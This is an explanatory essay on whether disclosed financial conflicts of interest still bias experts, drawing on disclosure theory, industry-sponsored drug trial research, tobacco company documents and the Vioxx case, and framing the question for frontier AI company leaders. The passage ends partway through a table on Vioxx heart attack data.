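# Do financial conflicts of interest bias experts even when disclosed? The evidence and what it implies for AI company leaders

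## What a financial conflict of interest is and how disclosure is supposed to correct it

A person has a financial conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge impartially but could gain or lose money depending on their judgment. For example, a rheumatologist could keep a patient with arthritis on the standard drug he has taken before or refer him to a clinical trial. She recommends the trial and tells him that the manufacturer of the drug being tested will pay her a fee for the referral. The American Medical Association's 2005 code of ethics required doctors to tell patients about such fees. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes Sah's experiment based on a similar case.

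The rheumatologist's candour may not help the patient. Researchers who study advice have claimed that a financial stake biases the judgment of honest experts, and that disclosing the stake does not reliably correct the bias and can make it worse. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, finance and laboratory experiments, but the claim also extends to the leaders of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). These leaders tell governments and the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and what should be done about it, and many of them have fortunes that depend on the answer. Their stake is widely known, but if both parts of the claim are true, that knowledge protects the public less than one would hope.

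### A situation, not a misdeed

Medicine's usual framework for conflicts of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) separates the primary interest, the purpose of the professional activity, from secondary interests, which are whatever else the professional might want from it. For the rheumatologist, the primary interest is her patient's health and the secondary interest is the fee. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create what reasonable people would consider a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about the primary one.

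Thompson regards most secondary interests, such as wanting a fee, as legitimate within limits, and objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. He thinks ambition, recognition and loyalty to friends can influence decisions as strongly as money does. Rules concentrate on money because regulators can measure it.

The rheumatologist therefore has a conflict of interest even if the trial is the best option and she would have recommended it without being paid. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter of guidance for American medicine by an expert committee, insists that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. Professionals often miss this. A doctor may protest that she would never let a fee sway her, when nobody has accused her of that.

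Thompson judges a conflict by its circumstances instead of trying to find out whether the fee swayed the doctor. He thinks an investigation thorough enough to settle that would intrude on everyone involved and would usually fail, because doctors have several reasons for most decisions and do not always know their own motives. He also rejects the reply "judge my decision, not my finances". Patients go to doctors because they cannot judge such decisions themselves, and the people who can may manage to do so only after the damage is done.

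Thompson grades conflicts by how likely the secondary interest is to distort the judgment and by how much harm a distorted judgment would do. Distortion is more likely when the money is large relative to the professional's usual income, when the tie to the payer is long and close, and when the professional has more discretion. The harm grows with the number of people affected, and it is harder to contain when no independent reviewer can overrule the decision. A single referral fee scores low on most of these factors, while a seat on the manufacturer's board would score much higher. The scale is reasonable, but when Thompson proposed it he conceded that no systematic evidence linked the size of a payment to the risk of bias. The National Academies committee pointed to social science research in which even small gifts seemed to influence decisions.

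### Lies, biased advice and biased beliefs

Suppose the fee does influence the rheumatologist. That could mean at least three things, which people tend to run together.

She might lie. She knows that the standard drug suits this patient better and tells him that it doesn't.

She might give biased advice while her own judgment stays sound. Everything she says is true, but she talks at length about the trial's attractions and only briefly about the side effects, even though she would keep her own brother on the standard drug if he had the disease.

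Or her belief might be biased. She sincerely thinks the trial is better and would send her brother to it. But without the fee, she would have concluded otherwise from the same test results. This is self-serving bias, an unintended shift of belief towards what benefits the believer.

Professional work involves many small judgments that could reasonably go either way, and a slight self-serving bias in each of them adds up. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* says that a scientist with money at stake may be unwittingly biased when deciding which patients to enrol, scoring an outcome that calls for subjective judgment, or choosing a statistical method. Sah recalls accepting stationery and meals from drug company representatives as a young doctor in Britain. She and her colleagues were sure that their professionalism protected them, but she no longer believes it did.

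Doctors' choices for themselves are a useful way to look for biased belief, since nobody has a motive to mislead himself about his own cancer. Sah cites survey results on early prostate cancer, which surgeons can remove and radiation oncologists can irradiate, with similar five-year results. When asked what they would want as patients, 79% of the male surgeons chose surgery and 92% of the radiation oncologists chose radiation. Money need not be the cause, since years of training in one technique would have much the same effect, as would already believing in the technique before choosing to train in it. But the survey shows that professionals can sincerely believe in what they provide.

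Daylian Cain writes in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, his doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, that most people picture conflicts of interest as overt corruption, whereas research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional and unconscious. The reviews he cites for this are partly the work of his own supervisors, so it is fairer to treat the claim as a hypothesis than as a settled finding. The distinction matters because the threat of punishment can deter a liar but does little to someone who thinks she is telling the truth, and a listener who watches her for signs of dishonesty will find none.

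### The theory of disclosure

Disclosure means telling the people who rely on a judgment that the person who made it has a conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure and that some include nothing else. Cain quotes US Senator Philip Hart's 1975 argument that disclosure is a sufficient remedy in politics because voters learn of the conflict and decide for themselves whether it affected the official. Sah points out that disclosure also has a less principled appeal, because advisors can carry on as before and feel that they have done their duty.

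In theory, disclosure changes how both parties behave. The recipient discounts the advice, and the advisor, who wants people to value her advice, foresees this and avoids the conflict in the first place. Loewenstein and colleagues trace the theory to an economic model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An advisor knows something the recipient does not and sends him a message, and he then makes a decision that affects them both. Both are rational and know how far their interests diverge. In the standard textbook version, given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the truth is a number θ and the recipient's decision is a number a. The recipient's loss is (θ − a)², so he wants a to equal θ. The advisor's loss is (θ + b − a)², so she wants a to be higher than θ by b, which is her bias.

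Suppose the truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the advisor wants the recipient to settle on a number 10 higher than the truth. The advisor then cannot give exact advice that the recipient will believe. If the recipient believed exact figures, an advisor who knew that the truth was 40 would report 50. The recipient would expect this and subtract 10, so the advisor would report 60, and so on.

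Vague advice can still be honest. Suppose the advisor says "low" for any number under 30 and "high" for any number over it. The recipient then chooses the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the truth is 20, the advisor would like him to choose 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she honestly says "low". The line falls at 30 rather than 50 because, when the truth is exactly 30, she would like him to choose 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so she has no preference.

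With a bias of 10, the advisor cannot credibly draw any finer distinction than this. With a bias of 5, she can credibly distinguish three ranges, and with a bias of 25, her advice carries no information. The recipient's typical error (the square root of his average squared error) is about 29 points with no advice, 18 with an advisor whose bias is 10, and 13 with one whose bias is 5. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, the recipient can expect to gain more from the advice when the two parties' interests are closer.

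The recipient's decisions in this example average 50, the same as the true values, so the advisor's bias gains her nothing over the long run, and both of them lose precision. She would serve even her own interests better if she could commit to reporting exact figures honestly. This is a respectable argument for expecting advisors to shed conflicts that everyone can see.

However, the model supports disclosure less firmly than its reputation suggests. As Cain notes, Crawford and Sobel assumed that the recipient knows the advisor's incentives, and they did not examine what happens when he doesn't, which is the situation disclosure is meant to change. In the example, a recipient who wrongly took the advisor for impartial would accept her inflated figure and end up at most 10 points too high, while a recipient who knows her bias is typically off by 18. Disclosure makes the recipient stop trusting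 her exact figures, which were useful despite their small bias. With a large bias, the comparison reverses. If the advisor wants 50 points more than the truth, the credulous recipient is typically off by about 41, while a recipient who ignores her and guesses 50 is typically off by 29. So even between perfectly rational people, the value of disclosure depends on the size of the stake, unless it also persuades the advisor to give the stake up.

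In Crawford and Sobel's model, the advisor knows the truth and decides how much of it to pass on. The model fits advisors who lie or knowingly give biased advice, but not advisors whose own beliefs are biased, because they don't know the truth.

### Cain's three conditions

Real recipients are not the rational agents of the model, and Cain sets out what they would have to manage. Disclosure works if

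1. the recipient can estimate whether, and how far, the conflict has influenced the advisor;
2. the recipient can correct for that influence;
3. the disclosure has no harmful effects of its own, or none that the recipient fails to correct.

The arthritis patient would find it hard to estimate the fee's influence because he learns only that there is a fee. If he knew that it had raised his doctor's sincere estimate of the trial by exactly 10 points, he could subtract 10 and her bias would do him no harm. In The Carlat Report's *Jerome P. Kassirer, M.D. on Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, makes the same complaint about medical articles, that even a reader who knows about an author's financial conflict does not know how to interpret it. Cain argues that the patient would need to know how seriously the doctor takes professional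 norms, how much the money tempts her, and how incentives distort judgment in general. If he thinks of bias as corruption, he will decide that his doctor of three years isn't a crook and subtract nothing. Cain cites a study in which many patients agreed that gifts and payments might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor.

Correcting for the bias is a separate difficulty, because people find it hard to set aside a number once they have heard it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a date, and said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. They then guessed the actual year, which was 451. People whose phone numbers produced later dates tended to guess later years. If an obviously meaningless number can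 influence an estimate, a doctor's recommendation will surely influence even a patient who has resolved to discount it.

Experiments have made the condition that disclosure should not itself do harm the most contested of the three. In a guessing game about jars of coins, advisors who had to disclose their stake exaggerated more than those who kept it hidden. People who heard the scenario about the rheumatologist and the fee trusted the advice less, yet felt more awkward about turning it down.

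Thompson concludes that disclosure may be necessary but is usually not sufficient, partly because a patient who dislikes what his doctor discloses may have no other doctor to go to. He describes two stronger remedies. Institutions can manage the conflict, for instance by making the professional sell her shares or by having a colleague with no stake obtain the patient's consent, or they can bar her from the decision. Both require someone in authority to know about the conflict, so some disclosure has to come first.

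### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles both parts of the claim. Comparisons of industry-funded and independent studies involve real experts and large sums, but any gap between them could come from lies, biased belief, companies burying their failures, or companies choosing to test products that were better. Internal company records can show what executives knew and when, so they are strong evidence of deliberate concealment but weak evidence of sincere error. Many become public through lawsuits, so the worst cases are over-represented. Experimenters can randomly assign who pays the expert, which shows whether the money caused the difference, and can pay participants for accurate private estimates to see whether their beliefs shifted along with their advice. But the sums are usually small, and the parties are often strangers who will never meet again. Experiments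 on disclosure have the same weakness. Most also assign the conflict, so they can't test the benefit the theory most clearly predicts, which is that advisors will refuse conflicts they would have to disclose. Disclosure laws cover many thousands of working doctors who can refuse payments, but a national law leaves few doctors outside it for comparison, and prescribing habits change for many other reasons in the same years.

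## Comparisons of industry-funded and independently funded research

Most reports of clinical trials name the funder. Researchers can therefore compare trials paid for by a company with a product to sell with trials of similar treatments paid for by governments, universities or charities, and count how often each group favoured the product. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, and that the best-known summary included 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials. The gap in favourable results between company-funded studies and comparable studies with other funders is called the sponsorship effect.

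### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published the 2017 edition of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. The review covers drugs and medical devices, and expresses the gap between industry-funded and independently funded research as a risk ratio. For example, *For-Profit Trials Show Positive Outcomes More Often Than Non-Profits, JAMA Study Finds*, in the drug trade publication The Pink Sheet, describes a study in which 67.2% of trials with for-profit funders favoured the newer treatment, against 49% of trials with non-profit funders. The risk ratio is 67.2 divided by 49, or 1.37. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups favoured the newer treatment equally often.

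Lundh and his colleagues pooled 25 papers and found that company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to report that a product worked. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 1.17 to 1.37. If 49 of every 100 independent trials favoured a product, about 62 of every 100 company-funded trials would. Across 29 papers, company-funded trials were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, with an interval of 1.19 to 1.51. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

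The Cochrane review had much less evidence on side effects. Only four papers compared how often the findings on harm were favourable, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Company studies could therefore have reported favourable findings on harm about a third less often than independent ones, or nearly three times as often. Cochrane calls the two groups' harms results "similar", but it is safer to say that whether they differ is unknown.

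The reviewers checked whether the company trials had been run less carefully, using the ratings Cochrane uses to judge a trial's risk of bias. The two groups did not differ in how the investigators allocated patients to treatments, whether they hid the allocation from those enrolling patients, how many patients they lost track of, or whether they reported all the outcomes they had measured. The company trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is receiving which treatment, with a ratio of 1.25. Blinding should make a trial harder to bias, so if anything this difference should have narrowed the gap.

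The reviewers conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results through biases that the standard ratings miss. Their data show only that industry funding and favourable results are correlated, which does not establish that one causes the other. Companies and universities differ in which products they test and how they test them, and some of those differences don't reflect bias.

### Better drugs or easier tests

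An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), pooled 18 comparisons and reported an odds ratio of 4.05. This can't be compared directly with Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27, because an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the risk ratio for the same data. In the JAMA example, about 67% of trials with for-profit funders favoured the new treatment, which is odds of about 2 to 1, while the odds for the non-profit trials were about even. The odds ratio is therefore 2.1, although the risk ratio is 1.37. If half of independent trials were favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 80% of company trials were, a risk ratio of about 1.6, which is still larger than Cochrane's. Seven of the 18 comparisons concerned economic studies of whether a drug is worth its price, which leave the analyst more room for choice.

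Lexchin and colleagues rejected poor methods as an explanation for the more favorable results of company-funded research, as Cochrane later did for the same reason. Thirteen of the studies they reviewed assessed research quality, and none found the company-funded work to be worse.

They also doubted that companies simply test drugs that are more likely to succeed, because the evidence they had suggested that researchers cannot predict trial results. They seem to have discounted this explanation too quickly. A company sees early data on its own compounds, drops the weak ones, and has good reason to spend its money on the most promising. An honest company that did this well would get favorable results more often than a university that tested drugs out of curiosity.

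The third explanation was the choice of comparator, meaning what the new drug is tested against. One study of trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, found that 60% of company trials compared a new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, versus 21% of publicly funded trials. Lexchin and colleagues also describe a company that tested its antifungal drug, fluconazole, against a drug that the body absorbs poorly when taken by mouth, as it was in the trial. In company trials of anti-inflammatory drugs, when the doses were not equivalent, the sponsor's drug was usually given at the higher dose. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug as the control.

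Companies sometimes have a legitimate reason to use an easy comparator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing new antidepressants against both a placebo and the current standard treatment, so a company that runs placebo trials may only be following that advice. But risk-of-bias ratings could miss a real problem with easy comparators, because they assess how well investigators answered their question, not who chose it. Investigators can allocate patients at random, blind everyone and lose no patients to follow-up, and still have compared a full dose of one drug with too low a dose of another.

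The fourth explanation was publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results but not unfavourable ones. Lexchin and colleagues found that company-funded research was less likely to be published, and they mention several high-profile cases in which manufacturers tried to block studies that went against their products. But the studies they drew on had not checked whether the unpublished research was unfavourable.

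The sponsorship effect does not appear everywhere. One study in Lexchin's review found no difference by funder among HIV treatment trials monitored by the US National Institutes of Health. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies, five of which found an association between industry funding and positive results. The only two that searched for trials systematically were among the six that found no association, so the surgical evidence gives little reason to expect a gap as large as the one in drug research.

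### The same drugs under different sponsors

Comparing trials of the same two drugs run by parties with different interests would help separate the funder's influence from the choice of drug and comparator. Trials of one drug against another are useful for this because each drug may have a manufacturer that wants it to win. For *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) collected 192 trials that compared a cholesterol-lowering statin with another drug. They took the link between company funding and favourable results as known for placebo trials, but wrote that little was known about drug–drug trials.

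For *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom collected double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics going back to the 1970s. Her main analysis uses the 509 that had been published. She counted a drug as sponsored in a trial if its manufacturer or marketer had paid for the trial, if an author worked for the company or declared a tie to it, or if the data came from the company's website. She then compared each drug's results when it was sponsored with its results when it was not, in trials against the same competitor.

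Oostrom's leading example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993 to compete with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials comparing the two drugs, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to draw a conclusion from, so she made the same comparison for every pair of drugs whose trials had different sponsors.

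For example, patients in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine "respond" if their score on a depression scale falls by at least half. In trials sponsored by paroxetine's maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine and 31% of those on placebo responded, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without that sponsorship, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, an advantage of 2 points. She calculates the sponsorship effect as the difference between the two advantages, 14 points.

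Across all the pairs, a drug's advantage over its competitor was 0.17 standard deviations (a unit that allows comparison across different scales) larger when its maker sponsored the trial. The average difference between two treatments in a trial was 0.35, so the sponsorship effect was about half as large. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, from a base of 39%.

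Oostrom's data confirm that companies test more effective drugs than academics and governments do and choose weaker comparison drugs, as earlier researchers suspected. A simple count of company wins therefore reflects these differences as well as the influence of funding. Her method removes those two factors, and a large funding effect remains.

The effect was 83% of the average advantage when she looked only at trials with industry funding on all sides, compared with 39% when she compared company trials with unsponsored ones. This gap is what one would expect if funding matters, because academic researchers comparing Effexor and Prozac have no financial reason to favour either drug, while Wyeth and Eli Lilly want opposite results. Drug quality can't explain the effect, since how well Effexor works relative to Prozac doesn't depend on who funds the trial.

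Oostrom's evidence has some weaknesses. The effect for antipsychotics alone was about half as large and could be due to chance. When Oostrom gave more weight to trials with more patients, the overall effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10, which suggests that small trials account for much of it. Sponsored trials also tend to come earlier in a drug's life, when lucky results may have helped it win approval, but restricting the analysis to trials after approval lowered the estimate only to 0.145. Psychiatrists measure depression by rating patients on a scale, and Oostrom notes that this leaves more leeway than a laboratory test would.

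### Trials that stayed in the drawer

Since the drugs and their competitors were the same, the sponsor must have affected either how investigators ran the trials or which trials the public saw. Oostrom looked first at how the trials were run. For the same pair of drugs, sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and similarly ill patients. Adjusting for all of these reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. She estimates that the design features she could observe explain 4% of the effect, but the margin of error reaches as high as 45%. She also could not observe some features, such as how willing patients were to take their pills, so design may explain more than 4%.

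Publication made a much clearer difference. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, obtained from regulators, registries and the companies themselves. Sponsored drugs that did better in a trial were much more likely to have that trial published, but she found almost no such relationship for unsponsored drugs. Journals were evidently willing to print disappointing results from researchers without a sponsor, so the most likely reason for the missing company trials is that the companies did not try to publish them.

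Selective publication can mislead readers even when the trials themselves are sound. Suppose that two antidepressants are equally good and the maker of one runs four trials comparing them. By chance, its drug comes out slightly ahead in two and slightly behind in two, and the company publishes only the two favorable trials. Even if every patient took the assigned pill, the psychiatrists scored honestly without knowing who was on which drug, and the published numbers are correct, a doctor who reads the literature will believe that the company's drug is better.

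How much of the sponsorship effect comes from unpublished trials depends on how many there are. Oostrom found 163 antidepressant trials entered in a public registry between 2006 and 2010, but her data contained results for only 23% of them, about one in four. Her estimate of the effect fell by 20% when she added the unpublished trials she had, by about half when she assumed that each of those stood for four such trials, and by about 90% when she assumed that every trial in her sample, published or not, was one of four.

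She calls the 90% figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and its standard errors are large. To reach it, she counted each unpublished trial she had 19 times, assuming that the trials still missing resemble those few. Publication bias probably explains more than half of the effect and may explain nearly all of it.

If hidden trials are the main problem, pre-registration should help, because publicly fixing a study's methods and outcome measures before the results are known makes the trial harder to hide. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. Oostrom estimated a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was roughly zero among trials she could match to a registry entry, but these made up only 12% of her sample, and their difference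 from unregistered trials was borderline statistically significant.

A 2007 US law required companies to report results, and attitudes to transparency shifted over the same period, so Oostrom does not claim that registration alone caused the fall in the sponsorship effect. Registration is also an odd explanation because only about a quarter of registered trials report results even now. It lets others notice when a trial's results are missing and embarrass the sponsor, but it does not give doctors the results. The fall is good evidence that rules can reduce the sponsorship effect, but weaker evidence about which rule matters.

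*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) disputes this kind of bias. It examines what industry influence would have to look like to meet Cochrane's definition of bias, and argues from a case study that nobody can simply assume company-funded studies give different results. It concludes that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias and stop stigmatising private research because of its funding. This is sensible advice for judging a single trial, since a well-run company trial is better evidence than a sloppy academic one. It is less convincing as an account of the whole literature. If the distortion comes from which trials companies run and which they publish, each trial can pass every check and the literature can still mislead. One case study also cannot show that the average gap across thousands of trials isn't real.

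### Conclusions, and the people who draw them

Choosing a weak comparator or shelving a trial is often a company's decision, and it can mislead doctors without biasing any expert's judgment. Interpreting a trial's results depends more on the kind of judgment that a financial stake might bias. In the six papers where the Cochrane reviewers could make the comparison, conclusions agreed with results less often in company studies than in independent ones (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If conclusions matched results in 80 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 66 of every 100 company studies. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a digest of the review's 2012 edition, gives the example of corticosteroid research, where company-sponsored studies were more likely to conclude that the drugs were safe.

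Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Companies had funded 68% of them, 59% had authors from industry, and industry analysts took part in 47%. The conclusion of a company-funded trial may be the sincere view of an independent doctor, or the company's own staff may have written it.

A better test would separate payments to investigators from funding for the trial. The two usually occur together, which is why earlier studies of investigators' ties gave conflicting answers, according to *The ties that bind*, an editorial in the *BMJ*. It accompanied a study that tried to separate them, *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017). The researchers took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 in leading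 clinical journals. They treated the first and last authors as the principal investigators and looked for payments to them from the drug's manufacturer, including consulting and speaking fees, travel, shares, salaries and patents. They excluded research grants because those go to institutions.

Of the 132 trials in which at least one principal investigator had a financial tie, 103 (78%) were positive, meaning that the drug met its main goal. Of the 63 trials without such a tie, 33 (52%) were positive, which gives an odds ratio of 3.2. Adjusting for whether industry had funded the trial raised the ratio to 3.6, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 7.7. Adjusting for trial size, phase, comparator, blinding and several other features made little difference.

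So the personal tie predicted a positive result even after accounting for who funded the trial. The most informative trials would be ones that a company did not pay for, run by investigators who take its consulting fees. Only about 60 of the trials had no industry funding, and going by the reported percentages, fewer than 20 of those had an investigator with a tie. Among these 60 or so trials, the odds ratio was 2.5, but its interval ran from 0.42 to 15, so the effect could be absent or very large. The odds ratio for investigators in company-funded trials was 3.4, which is a firmer estimate.

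Ahn and colleagues say their study cannot establish causation. Unpublished trials could distort its results, as they distort comparisons of funders, if companies withhold failed trials run by their own consultants more often than universities withhold theirs. Of the 397 investigators, 52 were also employees of the manufacturer, and their trials reveal little about how a consulting fee affects an outsider. Companies may also prefer to hire specialists who are best at running trials, or who already think well of the drug.

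### What declaring the funding did

Nearly all of these comparisons depend on declarations. The researchers could sort the trials by funder because the trial reports named their funders, so the gap that Cochrane measured is among studies whose funding was mostly public. Likewise, 197 of the 231 investigators with personal ties in the *BMJ* sample had declared them in the paper itself. The other 34 had the opportunity to declare their ties but did not, and Ahn and colleagues found those ties by searching other papers, Google and public databases. When they counted only the declared ties, the odds ratio was still 2.9.

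Declaration had therefore not removed the sponsorship effect from the published record. The gap might have been wider if funding had stayed secret, but nobody has a matching set of trials to test this. Journals ask for declarations mainly so that readers can make allowance for funding. Oostrom points out that if doctors and regulators already discounted company trials by the right amount, changing who paid for them would not affect prescriptions. There is some evidence that doctors do discount, although in a randomised trial described in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, telling general practitioners about funding and authors' interests had no large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

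Even a reader who tries to allow for a sponsor's influence can't fully correct for it, because funding statements appear only on published papers and much of the distortion comes from trials that were never published. A doctor who learns that Wyeth paid for a trial of Effexor does not learn how many other trials Wyeth ran. She can find that in a trial registry, which may be why registration seems to have helped more than funding statements. The most recent reporting standards call for somewhat more than the names of funders. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends describing any procedures that reduced the risk of authors' interests influencing the trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, its counterpart for trial protocols, treats disclosure as the basis for a plan to manage the conflict.

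None of these studies recorded what an investigator believed, so even the study of personal ties cannot show that money bent anyone's judgment.

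## Company records: tobacco, Vioxx and what journals were told

Published papers rarely show what anyone intended, but internal company records can, and a court can force a company to hand them over in a lawsuit. Researchers have closely studied such files from American cigarette makers, from Merck on the painkiller Vioxx, and from Monsanto on the weed killer glyphosate. The memos and emails let researchers compare what staff told one another with what they told journals and the public.

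### The cigarette makers' research council

In December 1953 the heads of several of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The press had taken up a recent finding that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice gave them tumours. The executives hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and in January 1954 they ran an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

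The council gave grants to university scientists on the recommendation of scientific advisers. Much of this money funded research on the general biology of cancer and other diseases, which was useful but unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused them. The companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" that the advisers did not review.

Some company staff had fewer doubts than the advertisement expressed. Ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson,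 told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

Yeaman's memo does not prove that Brown & Williamson's chief executive lied 31 years later, since he may have talked himself into his answer. The evidence of a deliberate plan is stronger for the company than for any one person in it. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo contains the words "Doubt is our product", and in 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking. People who compare other industries, including AI, with tobacco usually have this kind of conduct in mind.

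### Reviews of passive smoking

By the 1980s, research on passive smoking had become a new threat to tobacco companies. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews of this research published between 1980 and 1995. A review leaves much to its author's judgment, including which studies to count and how much weight to give each one. Very few of the 106 were systematic.

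Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry reached that conclusion in 29 of their 31 reviews, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, only affiliation still predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news report on the study, misreported the odds ratio of 88 as "88 times more likely". Affiliated authors found no harm 94% of the time and unaffiliated authors 13% of the time, which makes affiliated authors about seven times as likely to find no harm. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews went against the industry. Even so, the gap is far larger than any in the comparisons of drug trials.

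The adjustment for quality rules out that affiliated authors reached their conclusions merely by writing worse reviews, but it doesn't show whether the affiliation or the opinion came first. Ten reviews by authors with no known tie also found no harm, so some scientists seem to have doubted the danger without being paid to. A company wanting favourable reviews could have looked for such people and offered them work, which would produce an enormous odds ratio even if the money never changed anyone's mind.

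Readers were in no position to make allowances either way, since three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

### A declaration that met the rules

In May 2003 the *BMJ* published a study of passive smoking by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat, who used data the American Cancer Society had gathered on Californians since 1960. They found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from heart disease or lung cancer. Unlike most earlier reviewers, they declared their interests. Enstrom said he had received research money from the tobacco industry in recent years because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere. Kabat said he had taken no tobacco industry money until the previous year, when he reviewed evidence for a law firm with tobacco clients. Both said they were lifelong non-smokers who wanted an accurate answer.

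Bero, Glantz and Hong (2005), in *The limits of competing interest disclosures*, compared this declaration with tobacco company documents in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. They accepted that it met the journal's requirements, but the documents showed that the authors had long-standing financial and working relationships with the industry that readers could hardly have gathered from a few lines about recent funding. In 1997, for instance, Enstrom wrote to Philip Morris that he needed a substantial commitment of research money to compete with the "large mountain" of existing epidemiological data and opinion.

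Enstrom's letter can be read as a sales pitch, or as a complaint from someone who sincerely thought the existing evidence was wrong and could find nobody else to pay for his research. He has defended the study as legitimate science. But the letter is more useful than the declaration for deciding how far to discount the study, because it shows that he told the sponsor which body of evidence he hoped to challenge. Bero and colleagues concluded that requiring authors to disclose their ties to the industry may not give readers or reviewers a full picture.

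Bero and her colleagues studied only one declaration, which they chose because the paper was already notorious, and they did not measure how readers responded. Still, their case study shows a weakness in disclosure that arises before any of the psychological ones. Cain's first condition is that the recipient can estimate the conflict's influence, and a declaration can satisfy every rule while omitting the facts needed to do so. Fuller declarations would help only up to a point, as Horton (2003) recognised in *Agreeing the limits of conflicts of interest*. He asked how much conflict of interest editors can allow before a study's findings become unsafe or too uncertain to contribute anything, and declaring the conflict does not answer that question.

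### Three heart attacks missing from a trial

Merck introduced Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 as a painkiller that would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. To show this, it ran the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with the older drug naproxen in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results on 23 November 2000. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after finding that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

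During the lawsuits that followed, a subpoena produced a memo dated 5 July 2000. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) used it to show that the article their journal had published left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, and that at least two of its authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. Those authors had known at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions, which gave them ample time to add the cases. The editors also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted on 18 May.

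The editors recalculated the results with the three cases included:

| | Without the three cases | With the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks on Vioxx | 17 | 20 |
| Heart attacks on naproxen | 4 | 4 |
| Relative risk, all patients | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Relative risk, patients with no medical need for aspirin | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

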